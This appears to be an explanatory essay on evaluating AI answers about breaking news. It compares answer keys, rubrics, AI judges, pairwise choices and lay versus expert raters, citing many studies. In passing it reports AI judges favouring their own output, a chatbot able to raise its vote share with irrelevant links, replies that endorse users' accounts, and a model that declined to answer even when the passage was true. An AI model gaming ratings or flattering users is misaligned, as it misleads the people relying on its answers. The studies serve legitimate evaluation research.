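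Asking a large sample of users is a better way to learn how they perceive the answers than having a panel of political scientists guess. Nobody has to establish the facts first, so an evaluator could run the same test on the first evening of a war. However, perceived slant is different from inaccuracy, and the researchers caution that people may see a political slant in objective information.

Hall also co-wrote the NewsBench paper, which measures political lean with the experts' flowchart instead. The two methods can give different results without either being faulty. For example, an answer that corrects a false claim popular with one party's voters could pass the flowchart and still seem biased to most of those voters.

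## Whether software can grade answers while the facts are unsettled

On the first evening of a war, readers can tell a pollster how an AI's answer looks to them, but they can't check the death toll it gives while officials are still counting. Suzgun and colleagues note that coverage of a developing story begins incomplete and changes as new facts emerge. Anyone who grades answers automatically has to allow for both. An invented example shows how much a grade can depend on the grading method.

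Suppose a missile hits an apartment building. At 09:00, hospitals confirm 12 deaths. At noon, the regional governor announces a provisional toll of 30. A week later, investigators find that rescue teams counted some victims twice, and the official toll falls to 21. At 12:15 on the first day, a user asks three chatbots how many people have died. Chatbot A takes its number from an anonymous post online.

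| Answer at 12:15 | Fixed key (21) | Key for 12:15 (30) | Rubric (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "21 people died." | Right | Wrong | 0 |
| B: "30 people died." | Wrong | Right | 1 |
| C: "Hospitals have confirmed 12 deaths. The governor's provisional toll is higher." | Wrong | Wrong | 3 |

The rubric awards one point for a figure that hospitals or officials had published by then, one for naming the source, and one for separating confirmed deaths from provisional reports.

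Each method puts a different chatbot first. A passes under the fixed key because it repeated a rumor that happened to be right. B passes under the key for 12:15, even though it presented a provisional number as a fact. C fails under both keys because it gives neither number, although a careful editor would probably choose its answer. An evaluator who had fixed the key at 09:00 would have looked for 12 and passed only C.

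The rubric's ranking isn't neutral either. C left out the governor's figure, which many users would want. If the rubric gave two more points for the latest official figure, B would tie with C. Even if the true death toll were known, somebody would still have to decide how many points to give for including that figure.

### Answer keys with a time attached

A time-stamped answer key records each figure, who published it and when. To grade an answer, a program finds the latest entry that existed when the chatbot replied. In the example, the expected answer would be 12 at 10:30, 30 at 12:15 and 21 a fortnight later. Software could add entries automatically from a ministry's website, so the key could keep up with a story that changes by the hour.

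The evaluator must still make some difficult choices. A chatbot that answers at 12:01 is unlikely to have the figure the governor gave at noon, so it seems fair to accept the older figure for a while. The hospitals and the governor may also be counting different things, in which case the noon figure doesn't replace the morning one. And the answer key contains only what sources had published, so a chatbot gets no credit for questioning the governor's figure, even with good reason.

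Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested something similar on internet engineering standards, which are regularly replaced by newer ones. An answer that cites an old standard is correct if the question concerns a date before the replacement and wrong if the question concerns a later date. The researchers gave four AI judges the answer, the date, and descriptions of the old and new standards. The judges handled dates well and accepted nearly all the old citations that were correct for the date in question.

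In other trials, all four judges also received a line from a record showing which standards had been replaced, and by what. When the record was correct, they caught nearly every outdated citation, as a simple lookup would have. The researchers then deleted half of the 48 replacements from the record, so that it wrongly listed 24 outdated standards as current. The table shows how many of those 24 errors each judge caught.

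| Judge | Without the record | With the incomplete record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

The judges did worse with an incomplete record than with none, even though they had enough evidence to notice many of the errors. Rewording the line to "no replacement recorded", which was true, didn't help. When the researchers warned the judges that the record was incomplete, or presented it as an unverified note, the first three judges again caught most of the errors they had started missing. They also went back to wrongly flagging standards that a newer document had updated but not replaced.

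This was a small test, and engineering standards are much tidier than war reporting. But an answer key for breaking news will often be a few updates behind, and an AI judge that isn't warned may pass an answer that the latest reports contradict. Evaluators should probably tell the judge when they last updated the key and give it the recent reports. The false alarms matter too, since a second article about the same strike may add to the first without replacing it.

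### Rubrics written before the event

Nothing in the three-point rubric is specific to missiles or apartment buildings, so an evaluator could write it in advance, as Forum AI does with its standards, and use it unchanged for a flood or a train crash. For each new event, an AI judge would pick out the claims in an answer, look up who had made them and whether anyone had confirmed them, and check whether the answer's wording matched what it found.

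The judge can't determine from a general standard which source deserves trust. Suppose the governor has a history of inflating casualty figures, and the anonymous post came from a nurse who had seen the hospitals' lists. Under the rubric, B still gets a point for the governor's number, and A gets nothing for the nurse's. An evaluator could add a rule about officials with poor records, but someone would have to know which officials those were.

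The rubric also gives no way to identify the most important claim. An answer might handle the death toll carefully but state as fact which army fired the missile, the claim most likely to provoke retaliation. If every claim counts equally, that answer will score well. A better rubric would give more weight to claims about responsibility, because experience of earlier strikes suggests that they matter. Nobody has comparable experience of an unprecedented event, so the most important claim may be one that no rubric mentions.

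Journalists find it hard to write general criteria even for routine work. For *Towards Real-World Validity in Generative AI Benchmarks*, Li, Hagar and colleagues (2025) held a one-day workshop for 23 people from newsrooms, universities and related organizations in the United States to design tests of AI for journalism. Participants valued accuracy but thought internal tools could be less accurate than those whose output goes to the public. They worried that working faster would leave less time for checking, and that bolder claims by competitors would tempt newsrooms to overstate their confidence. Several groups also asked who should count as an expert, since editors, lawyers and audiences might set different standards.

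Many participants preferred a framework that each newsroom could adapt, rather than a single benchmark for the whole industry. An adaptable framework also seems right for news about unfamiliar events. An evaluator could write the general rules in advance and add a few specific ones on the day. The workshop didn't test any rubrics, though, so it is evidence of where practitioners expect difficulty, not of how badly a general rubric would perform.

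Even a good rubric depends on a judge that applies it properly, and some AI judges are biased against cautious answers. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested for this bias by adding phrases such as "I'm not sure" to chatbot answers without changing their substance. The judges had an answer key and only had to decide whether each answer was correct. Meta's small Llama 3 model accepted 95% of one set of correct answers in their original form but only 48% once they expressed doubt. A larger version's acceptance rate fell from 95% to 92%. Human judges didn't show the same bias.

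Those judges are old, and the larger ones were less affected, so the problem may be much smaller today. The test also added doubt to answers that didn't need it, whereas the governor's figure really is provisional. Still, evaluators who want to reward appropriate caution should check that their judge does. They could have it grade the same answers with and without the caveats, which would take little effort.

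### AI judges and events after their cutoff

If the missile strike happened after an AI judge's knowledge cutoff, the judge can't check the death toll from memory. It may still be able to check other parts of the answer, such as when the war began. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) found that models could verify some newly published claims from older information, because the claims concerned historical events or long-standing policies.

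For everything else, the judge needs documents. Models seem to read unfamiliar news about as well as familiar news once they have it. *Knowledge Synthesis Review Framework* (2026) tested fact extraction on 27 news documents from after the models' cutoffs and on a larger set that included older ones. Accuracy on the new documents was 87% for GPT-5, 89% for Claude and 85% for Gemini, compared with 80%, 80% and 75% on the full set. The paper attributes the higher scores to the simpler layout of the newer articles.

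#### When the judge remembers something different

An event can also make the judge's training data out of date. Suppose a president resigns this morning after twenty years in office, and a chatbot's answer and the answer key both give the successor's name. The judge should follow the key, even though its training data still has the old president in office.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested whether judges do this. They replaced the correct answer in an answer key with a wrong one, wrote responses matching each version of the key, and asked 13 AI judges to grade the responses against the key they were given. Some replacements were random, such as an unrelated person's name for a question about a goalkeeper, and others were plausible, such as another goalkeeper's name.

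GPT-4o often relied on its memory instead of the altered key. On FreshQA, which includes questions about facts likely to change, its accuracy fell from 97% to 64% when the replacement answer was random and from 98% to 90% when it was plausible. The judges were especially likely to reject responses that matched the altered key. GPT-5's accuracy fell by no more than three percentage points on any of the four question sets. Stronger instructions reduced GPT-4o's errors but didn't eliminate them.

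The judges followed the answer key more closely on fast-changing facts, perhaps because they were less predisposed to particular answers. This is encouraging for grading death tolls and vote counts, but less so for the resignation of a president who seemed unlikely to leave office. Real news is rarely as absurd as some of the random replacements, so the larger drops probably overstate the danger. An evaluator can test whether judges follow the key when facts change by including a few answers that were wrong last month and are right today.

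Using a more recent model as the judge isn't a complete solution. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested whether models can recognize genuine academic citations and concluded that training on more recent data wasn't enough to make them reliable from memory. A model may have seen a paper during training and still fail to recall it. It could also fail to recall a minor news event from just before its cutoff.

#### Judges that search

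The obvious remedy is to let the judge search the web. *SAGE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2025) compared AI judges with and without search on five sets of questions. The searching judge writes a query, reads up to three results, summarizes them, and considers whether they support the answer. It then uses what it learned to write a better query. After a fixed number of rounds, it marks the answer correct or incorrect.

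The researchers had three models grade their own and one another's answers, then compared the verdicts with those of a GPT-4 grader that had the answer key. On FreshQA, which tests changing facts, the judges agreed with that grader 64% of the time without search and 80% with it, averaged over the nine pairings of judge and answering model. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, search raised agreement only from 82% to 84%. Without search, the judges tended to accept wrong answers.

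The models in this experiment are now several generations old, so current judges should be better with or without search. The grader that supplied the labels for these comparisons was also imperfect. More importantly, FreshQA questions had accepted answers when the researchers ran the test, but there was no accepted death toll for the missile strike at 12:15.

A software judge that searches the web would need two changes to grade answers about the strike fairly. First, the evaluator would have to prevent hindsight by limiting the judge to pages that existed when the chatbot replied, or by saving those pages at the time. Second, the judge would need a third verdict for claims that the evidence doesn't yet settle, because marking them "correct" or "incorrect" would imply more certainty than anyone has.

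#### When the early reports are wrong

Search gives the judge whatever the press is reporting, including the mistakes. *FutureBench* (2026) measured how readily models repeat false information about events after their cutoff. Without help, the models answered at most 10% of the questions correctly. When given a passage containing a false answer, GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1 mini adopted it more than 91% of the time. A condition called Verify made little difference to those two models.

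Verify did make Claude 3.7 more cautious. In 247 cases it stopped repeating the false answer, but it gave the correct answer in only four and declined to answer in the rest. It also declined more often when the passage was true, and its accuracy on true passages fell from 72% to 56%. These models were answering questions, not grading answers, but a judge that reads a false report has the same problem. If it has no other evidence, it can only withhold a verdict. That would often be the right response in the first hours of a crisis, although it would leave the evaluator without a score for some answers.

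Better sources would help more than better instructions. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) reaches the conclusion in its title and extends it to models that can reason and search the web. But curating context means choosing which sources to trust, which is one of the jobs Forum AI wants experts to do. An expert who picks ten good sources on the first morning might improve thousands of automated verdicts, which would be a much better use of the expert's time than grading the answers by hand.

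Evaluators can at least check an AI judge's grading on new events before relying on it. *BlindToChange* (2026) tests whether AI agents notice changes that happened after every tested model's cutoff. For each type of question, one of the researchers graded 100 responses that the AI judge had accepted and 100 that it had rejected, without seeing its verdicts. Responses that still mentioned the person affected but noted what had changed were the hardest to grade. Many answers about breaking news similarly combine old and new information, so a sample for checking a judge should include plenty of them.

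### Choosing between two answers

Another approach is to ask which of two answers is better, without using an answer key. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared this with rubric scoring on 30 legal tasks, such as advising a client on a contract. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 complete each task at three levels of quality by telling it how thorough, precise and willing to take a position it should be. Fifty-one experienced lawyers then either scored the versions with a rubric or compared them in pairs. Because the researchers had set the order of quality themselves, they didn't have to treat either method as the standard for judging the other.

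| Measure | Pairwise choices | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Individual judgments that favored the better version | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per evaluation | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The rubrics came from legal experts, so the result suggests that expert criteria don't guarantee good grades. The two versions got the same score on about three-quarters of the comparisons for individual criteria. The rubrics may have listed things that even the weaker version included.

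The individual judgments differed much less than the pooled results of 0.908 and 0.150. Pooling widened the gap, as in Condorcet's jury theorem. About 17 lawyers used each method on each task. If each lawyer picks the better of two versions 66.9% of the time, and their errors are independent, a majority of 17 will be right about 93% of the time. If each is right 54.2% of the time, the majority will be right only about 64% of the time.

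Better versions were usually longer, so the researchers collected 300 more comparisons in which they had reversed which version was longer. They estimate that about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over chance was associated with length. Without that share, pairwise choices would have favored the better version only about 56% of the time, not far above the rubrics' 54.2%. This isn't necessarily a bias, since longer legal work can cover more exceptions and may therefore be better. In news, though, a longer answer may just contain more unconfirmed detail.

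Pairwise comparison is attractive for novel events because nobody has to predict what will matter. A foreign correspondent could prefer C to B without first writing a rule about provisional tolls. But a preference doesn't show whether either answer is good. A correspondent asked to choose between A and B has to pick one, even though both state an unconfirmed number as fact. The legal tasks also concerned documents such as contracts and court filings, which don't change by the hour.

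#### Whether AI judges share experts' preferences

Yang and colleagues also tested eight AI graders, and all of them picked the better version more often when comparing pairs than when scoring with rubrics. But the average correlation between GPT-5.4's ordering and the lawyers' was only 0.375 with pairwise choices and 0.200 with rubrics.

*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024), the broadest test of such agreement, compared 11 models with human raters on 20 datasets. Agreement varied greatly from task to task. GPT-4o's average correlation with people on graded ratings was 0.50, but on medical safety its agreement with them was no better than chance. All the models agreed less with people about machine-written text than about human writing, which suggests they are less reliable for grading chatbots' answers.

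On graded ratings, every model agreed more closely with non-experts than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that non-experts and language models may both rely on superficial features, while experts apply stricter criteria, but they call this speculative. Their explanation fits Forum AI's argument that an uncalibrated AI judge resembles a novice. However, experts and non-experts mostly rated different things, so the tasks could explain the difference. The models date from 2024 or earlier.

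*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports that AI grades differed substantially from human examiners' assessments when models took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. The examiners worried that the models' "deceptive fluency" could fool inexperienced lawyers.

Adding more AI judges may not help if they make the same mistakes. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), a study of 42 judges, argues that consensus among language models is not the same as agreement with people. The near-unanimity of the AI graders in the BBC-based test is therefore weak evidence that their verdicts were right.

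#### Judging ideas that nobody has tried

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark from AI safety research, tests judgement without settled facts. The task is to choose the better of two research proposals before anyone has carried them out. Researchers scored AI-written proposals individually, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The benchmark uses the revised preferences as gold labels.

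The researchers' initial preferences matched those of colleagues only 53% of the time. After discussion, agreement rose to 68% among preferences the researchers held with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then kept only the pairs whose scores differed by at least two points out of five, which left 92. They estimate that another researcher would match the label on these pairs 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time.

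With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents but scored near chance on this one, so a model can evidently do extremely well on other tests and still predict experts' preferences poorly.

The comparison may be unfair to both the people and the models. A commenter on the forum LessWrong estimated that people in *TASTE* spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that the models couldn't search the web. Experts with more time might have chosen differently, and nobody will know which proposals were better until someone tries them.

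For news, how the benchmark was built may be more instructive than the scores. Baig and colleagues got usable labels by having experts talk to each other and by discarding close calls. An evaluator could bring experts together within hours of a missile strike. But discarding close calls would remove many of the questions that make an unprecedented event hard to judge, so a model could score well without being tested on them.

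### Developers' own tests of political balance

AI companies already use automated grading for contested political questions. OpenAI published a test of political bias in October 2025, and Anthropic published a test of even-handedness that November. Anthropic's test gives a chatbot paired requests from opposite political sides and uses a language model to compare the replies. OpenAI's grader checks for signs of bias, such as a chatbot presenting political opinions as its own or covering only one side.

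A company can use these tests to check whether a chatbot argues equally well for and against a new policy, even if nobody has settled who is right about it. Once someone has written the prompts, the company can run the tests the same day and repeat them on every new model.

The main objection is that the companies are grading themselves. Each chose the prompts, defined fairness and used its own model as a grader. Lee and colleagues cite research that found AI judges favor their own writing or that of closely related models. A company could reduce this problem by publishing its prompts, using a competitor's model as a second grader and letting outsiders check a sample of the verdicts. But it would still be using its own definition of fairness, as Forum AI does in NewsBench.

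Even-handedness is also only part of what a user needs while the facts are unsettled. If a supporter and an opponent of the war both asked about the missile strike at 12:15, a chatbot could treat them equally and still mislead them by telling each that 30 people had died.

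## Whether raters without domain knowledge grade AI answers worse

Evaluators who don't trust software to grade answers about unsettled news can pay people to do it. Forum AI objects that people without domain knowledge will grade them badly. The lay raters in Allen's and Godel's experiments came fairly close to professional fact-checkers, but they were judging human-written articles. Other researchers have compared lay and expert graders on machine-written text.

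In these comparisons, "worse" can mean that lay raters disagree with experts about individual answers, rank the chatbots differently, or overlook errors. Raters can fail in one of these ways and not in another. If experts score three chatbots 80, 70 and 60, and lay raters score them 95, 94 and 93, the lay raters are far too generous but still identify the best chatbot. Lay raters who match the experts on 95 answers out of 100 are still unreliable if the other five contain the only dangerous advice in the set.

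### Crowd workers and professional translators

Machine translation researchers encountered this problem before chatbots were common. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had crowd workers and professional translators re-grade news translations from a 2020 competition called WMT. For each of two language pairs, both groups graded ten sets of translations, most by machines and two or three by people. They used the same scale, from 0 for nonsense to 6 for a perfect translation. The last row of the table shows Spearman's rho, calculated from the published rankings.

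| | English to German | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals' highest and lowest average scores | 5.16 and 3.32 | 4.34 and 3.89 |
| Crowd's highest and lowest average scores | 5.31 and 4.85 | 5.11 and 4.83 |
| Correlation between the two rankings | 0.94 | 0.33 |

The crowd ranked the English-to-German translations in almost the same order as the professionals did, but was much worse at judging how far apart they were. Professionals placed the best machine translation 1.21 points behind the best human one, while the crowd placed it only 0.20 points behind. Someone who read only the crowd's scores might have concluded that machines had nearly caught up with people.

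For Chinese-to-English translation, where the professionals saw smaller differences in quality, the crowd's ranking bore little resemblance to theirs. The crowd rated one machine system above both human translations. Crowds may therefore be able to tell a strong system from a weak one, but not which of two strong systems is better. Leading chatbots are often close in quality, so the Chinese-to-English result is probably the better guide to how a crowd would rank them.

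Freitag and colleagues also had professionals mark each error and its severity, and used those scores as their gold standard. Most automatic metrics matched that standard better than WMT's official human scores did. For Chinese to English, the official scores came from crowd workers, and their ranking of the systems was negatively correlated with the professionals'. The crowd workers had compared each translation with an English reference instead of the Chinese original, which may partly explain the disagreement. The result supports Forum AI's low opinion of crowds, but it is awkward for the company because the automatic metrics did better than the crowd.

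### Agreement with experts

*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) compared an AI judge's preferences with those of lay people and experts in dietetics and mental health. The judge agreed with lay raters about 80% of the time but with experts only 60% to 64% of the time. Bavaresco and colleagues found a similar pattern on graded ratings.

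The figures don't show that lay raters and experts often disagreed with each other. If every verdict was a choice between two answers, the two groups could have agreed anywhere from 40% to 84% of the time. Agreement would be 40% if the judge disagreed with lay raters and experts on entirely different questions, and 84% if its disagreements with the two groups overlapped as much as possible.

*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compares crowd workers' and experts' scores for summaries on four criteria. Krippendorff's alpha between the crowd's median score and the experts' scores was 0.02 for coherence, 0.06 for relevance, −0.35 for consistency and −0.39 for fluency. Two AI judges agreed with the experts much more than the crowd did on every criterion except fluency. The crowd's most common score was 4 on all four criteria, while the experts' most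 common score varied by criterion. The workers seem to have scored each summary on a general impression instead of judging each criterion separately.

The negative alpha values may exaggerate the problem. If experts gave ten summaries a 5 and the crowd gave all ten a 4, alpha would be −0.90, even though both groups thought every summary was good. A constant one-point difference lowers alpha but wouldn't change which summary ranked first.

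Some disagreement between crowd workers and experts also comes from different standards rather than ignorance. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) reports a median weighted kappa of 0.33 between the two groups. It suggests that crowd workers give a speaker credit for meaning well, while experts apply formal definitions of empathy to what the speaker wrote.

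In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), five physicians and ten lay people rated three chatbots' answers to 30 medical questions from Reddit. The physicians rated ChatGPT highest for accuracy and completeness and lowest for potential harm, while the lay raters thought all three chatbots were about equally good. This difference may reflect the standards each group used rather than their ability to judge the answers.

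However, the researchers asked the two groups different questions. Lay people rated how easy the answers were to understand and act on, and how trustworthy they seemed. Three chatbots can differ in accuracy and still be equally easy to read. The ChatGPT answers that physicians rated as more accurate tended to be harder for lay people to understand. The experiment doesn't establish that lay people would have judged accuracy badly if asked.

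### Errors that raters miss

*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) asked lay people and trained raters to look for the same things in AI replies. GPT-5.6 replied to Reddit posts by people who were upset or wanted advice. It answered each post in three ways: with no special instructions, as a close friend, and as a therapist. Both groups judged whether a reply comforted the poster, offered another perspective, or endorsed the poster's account of what had happened and who was to blame.

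Ninety-four American adults and two raters from a university counseling program looked for these behaviors, using versions of the same rubric. About three lay people rated each reply. Two AI judges also used the rubric. The first three rows of the table give weighted kappa.

| | Comfort | Another perspective | Endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained raters with each other | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
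| Lay average with trained average | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| AI judges with trained average | 0.67 to 0.72 | 0.65 to 0.71 | 0.63 to 0.65 |
| Clear cases that a lay majority caught | 86% | 67% | 60% |

By majority vote, the lay raters missed 12 of the 30 cases of endorsement that both trained raters had marked, but they rarely saw endorsement where both trained raters saw none. With only 30 cases, the true share that lay raters catch could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%.

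On endorsement, the trained raters agreed with each other no better than the lay raters' average agreed with the trained raters' average. Comparing averages makes the lay raters look better, as it did in Allen's study, but the result suggests that endorsement is hard for anyone to recognize.

A larger lay panel would be more consistent. If *r* is the reliability of one rater, the reliability of an average of *k* raters is

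reliability = *k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*).

Chi and colleagues report an *r* of 0.29 for comfort and 0.08 for endorsement. To reach a reliability of 0.7, an evaluator would need about 6 lay raters per reply for comfort and about 27 for endorsement. Even then, the 27 raters might be consistently wrong. Two trained raters could be cheaper, though they did not agree strongly on endorsement either.

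#### When the medical professionals did worst

*Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) found the opposite of what Forum AI would predict. Twenty people read chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases section by section, marking any errors. They included medical professionals, people training for medical careers, and AI researchers. GPT-5 also looked for errors. A separate group of medical experts then ruled mainly on sections where the first readers had disagreed with one another or with GPT-5.

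| First readers | People | Errors they caught | Their flags that matched the final labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 6 | 37% | 90% |
| Students in medical fields | 6 | 22% | 89% |
| Medical professionals | 8 | 12% | 80% |

The people with the least medical training caught three times as many errors as the professionals. When fact-checkers made the rulings instead of medical experts, the least trained group still caught the most errors (35%), followed by the middle group (23%) and the professionals (11%).

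The most likely explanation is that the groups worked differently. The AI researchers and the students had to find at least one reference before judging an answer, while the professionals could rely on what they already knew. A pediatrician who reads quickly and recognizes most of an answer may miss a wrong freezing time for pork that a careful amateur would look up. The AI researchers may also have had more expertise in how chatbots go wrong.

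The groups were small and read partly different material, so the exact percentages don't mean much. The rulings were also shaky. When two medical experts ruled on the same section, they agreed 81% of the time, but nearly all their verdicts were "error" and alpha was only 0.05. They had also seen the first readers' and GPT-5's comments, which could have swayed them. The study suggests that an expert who works from memory can miss a great deal, and that a non-expert with a search engine may do better when the facts are already published, but it doesn't prove that doctors are bad at checking medical answers.

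Overall grades hid many of these errors. Most of the longer answers that the first readers unanimously gave the top rating for accuracy contained at least one section that the researchers ultimately counted as wrong. Evaluators can reduce this problem with any kind of rater by asking about each part of an answer separately.

Chi's lay raters also judged specific behaviors, but they couldn't use a search engine to find out whether a reply endorsed somebody's version of a family argument, so they had to recognize it themselves. Lay raters can probably make up for missing knowledge more easily on facts they can look up than on judgments like this.

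### Length, tone and citations

A rater who can't check the content of an answer still has to grade it. In *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, Huyen gives the example of a book summary. Anyone can reject a gibberish summary, but judging a coherent one may require reading the book. Most raters won't read it, so they grade the summary on whatever they can see on the page.

*All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August et al., 2021) tested whether 780 crowd workers could tell human writing from the output of early language models in stories, recipes and local news. On text from GPT-3, the workers were right 49.9% of the time, no better than the 50% expected from guessing. In a sample of the workers' explanations, comments about form, such as spelling and tone, were nearly twice as common as comments about content. Some workers took a spelling mistake as a sign of a human author and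 others as a sign of a machine.

Clark and colleagues tested whether raters could spot machine-written text, which is different from grading it, and they tested no experts, who might also have failed. But a rater who looks mainly at spelling and tone will learn very little about a modern chatbot, because its spelling is nearly always correct.

Lay and expert readers differed more clearly on translation. Freitag and colleagues included a German translation by linguists who had reworded an existing translation as freely as they could. Professionals ranked it above every machine translation, but crowd workers ranked it below two of them. The researchers think crowd workers prefer literal translations because these are easier to check.

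Tone can also hide differences between answers. In Chi's study, GPT-5.6 endorsed the user's interpretation 13 percentage points more often when it replied as a friend than when it replied as a therapist. Lay raters found the two kinds of reply almost equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 out of 4. Endorsement isn't always bad, since the user may be right, and the researchers didn't measure how anyone felt afterwards. But an evaluator who collected only helpfulness ratings would have missed the difference in endorsement.

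#### Votes for more citations

Citations matter most for chatbots that answer from the web. For *Search Arena* (2025), Miroyan, Wu and colleagues ran a public website where people asked a question, read answers from two unnamed chatbots with web search, and voted for the one they preferred. The site collected more than 24,000 conversations and 12,000 votes in seven weeks, from users in 136 countries.

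To find out what the voters liked, the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model, which estimates each chatbot's strength from its wins and losses. They added features of the answers, such as length. In its standard form, the probability that answer A beats answer B is then

P(A wins) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + β × d)).

Here s_A and s_B are the strengths of the two chatbots, d is the normalized difference between their answers on some feature, and β is how much that feature matters to voters.

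Longer answers did better (β = 0.33), and so did answers with more citations (β = 0.21). The researchers had a language model read the cited pages for about 800 conversations and decide whether each page supported the claim beside it. Citations that supported the claim helped an answer (β = 0.29), but irrelevant citations helped almost as much (β = 0.27). If two chatbots are equally strong, a one-unit difference in either kind of citation raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 57%. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

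Voters apparently treated a link as a sign of quality without checking where it led. A chatbot trained on such votes could improve its score by adding irrelevant links. But the finding is only a correlation, and answers with more irrelevant links may have been better in ways the researchers didn't measure.

More importantly for Forum AI's claim, Miroyan and colleagues didn't test whether experts have the same weakness. Three expert annotators judged 100 of the comparisons. Leaving out ties, they agreed with the voters 68% of the time, compared with 50% expected from random votes. But the researchers didn't report whether the experts opened the links. Some of the voters may also have been experts in what they were asking about.

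### Training, time and recruitment

Defenders of crowdsourcing can argue that evaluators usually pay raters little, give them little guidance and rush them. Better conditions should narrow the gap with experts, though the evidence on short training is discouraging. Clark and colleagues tested three kinds of training with 1,170 new workers: written advice, practice rounds with explanations, and side-by-side comparisons of human and machine text. The practice rounds worked best but raised overall accuracy only to 55%. On news, the improvement was about two percentage points.

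Raters may grade better with more careful preparation. *Automated Evaluation can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses* (2025) had 26 medical students grade AI answers to patients' questions about their hospital stays. A physician reviewed each student's first five sets of ratings and corrected misunderstandings of the rubric, but not differences of opinion. Three students then graded each answer independently. This costs much less than having physicians grade everything. But the students already knew some medicine, like the people who judged papers for TREC-COVID, so the method reduces the need for experts' time but still relies on domain knowledge.

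Raters who lack time can also appear to lack knowledge. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) paid 468 workers recruited through Prolific to grade 900 answers from AI assistants. On average, each worker agreed with the mean score of the other workers at an alpha of 0.32, while OpenAI's o3 agreed with the workers' mean score at 0.58. When the researchers looked at disagreements, they tended to side with o3, and they suggested that the workers may have known too little or spent too little time on each answer. An evaluator can fix a lack of time by paying workers to spend longer on each answer. But without a comparison group of experts, or of workers given more time, nobody can tell which problem was the main one.

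Crowdsourcing sites can also recruit people with domain knowledge. Cecil and Freedman found both their medical experts and their fact-checkers through Prolific, which certifies such skills. Forum AI's criticism concerns raters who lack knowledge, so it doesn't apply to every rater on a crowd platform. An evaluator might find a hundred nurses on such a site on the second day of an epidemic, but would have more trouble finding people who had studied the new virus.

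Finally, users can answer some questions better than experts, such as whether an answer seems politically slanted. Miroyan and colleagues point out that only the person who typed a question knows what they wanted from the answer. A user can say whether a chatbot's explanation of a ceasefire was clear, while a diplomat who already understands the ceasefire may judge that poorly. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) treat grading criteria from experts, lay users and language models as complementary, and look for the stage of an evaluation where each is most useful. An evaluator could, for example, have lay readers grade clarity and experts grade accuracy.

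### The step to novel events

Very little of this evidence concerns novel events. The translation study used news articles, but its raters needed to know German or Chinese, not the events reported. Clark and colleagues chose recent local news so that the models couldn't copy articles from their training data, but they removed every article that mentioned the coronavirus pandemic, the one unprecedented event available to them. The other studies that compared lay people with experts mostly dealt with health, emotional support and summaries.

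Search Arena comes closest, since some of its users asked questions that required live information. It offers slight evidence that voters notice outdated answers. They tended to vote against answers that cited Wikipedia, and the researchers think one reason is that it often lags behind the news. In one sports example, the voter preferred an answer that cited a news outlet with more recent information to one based on Wikipedia. But the researchers didn't analyze votes on recent events separately or compare them with experts' verdicts.

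Forum AI's claim that lay raters are bad at grading answers about novel events is therefore an inference from other subjects. Lay raters could do even worse on novel events than on those subjects. Cecil and Freedman's AI researchers could look up an established medical fact, but a rater who searches for the cause of an explosion an hour after it happened may find only rumors. The rater may then rely even more on the length, tone and links of the chatbot's answer, which are still easy to see.

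The gap between experts and other raters could also shrink on novel events, because experts don't have the missing facts either. Even on established medicine, Cecil and Freedman's medical experts said in 12% of their first judgements that they would have to do more research. An expert might still know which early reports to distrust, but none of these studies tested that skill.

The inference is weakest for facts about recent events that anyone can look up, such as a vote count, and stronger for judgements, such as whether an answer treats one side's account of an attack as settled. Chi's lay raters had a similar task, and they often failed to notice when a reply accepted a user's account of a quarrel.

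## Whether experts judge unprecedented events well

Experts may not grade AI answers any better than lay raters when an event is new to them too. There is little direct evidence on how well experts grade AI answers about unprecedented events, but there is more on when their intuitions are reliable, how well they forecast unfamiliar events, and how many errors they catch when they check AI-written claims.

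### Conditions for expert intuition

Goldfarb and colleagues base their case for experts partly on *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, a 2009 article by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgement, while Klein had studied professionals with excellent intuitions. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. They concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust if the environment is regular enough to offer reliable cues and the expert has had long practice with quick, clear feedback.

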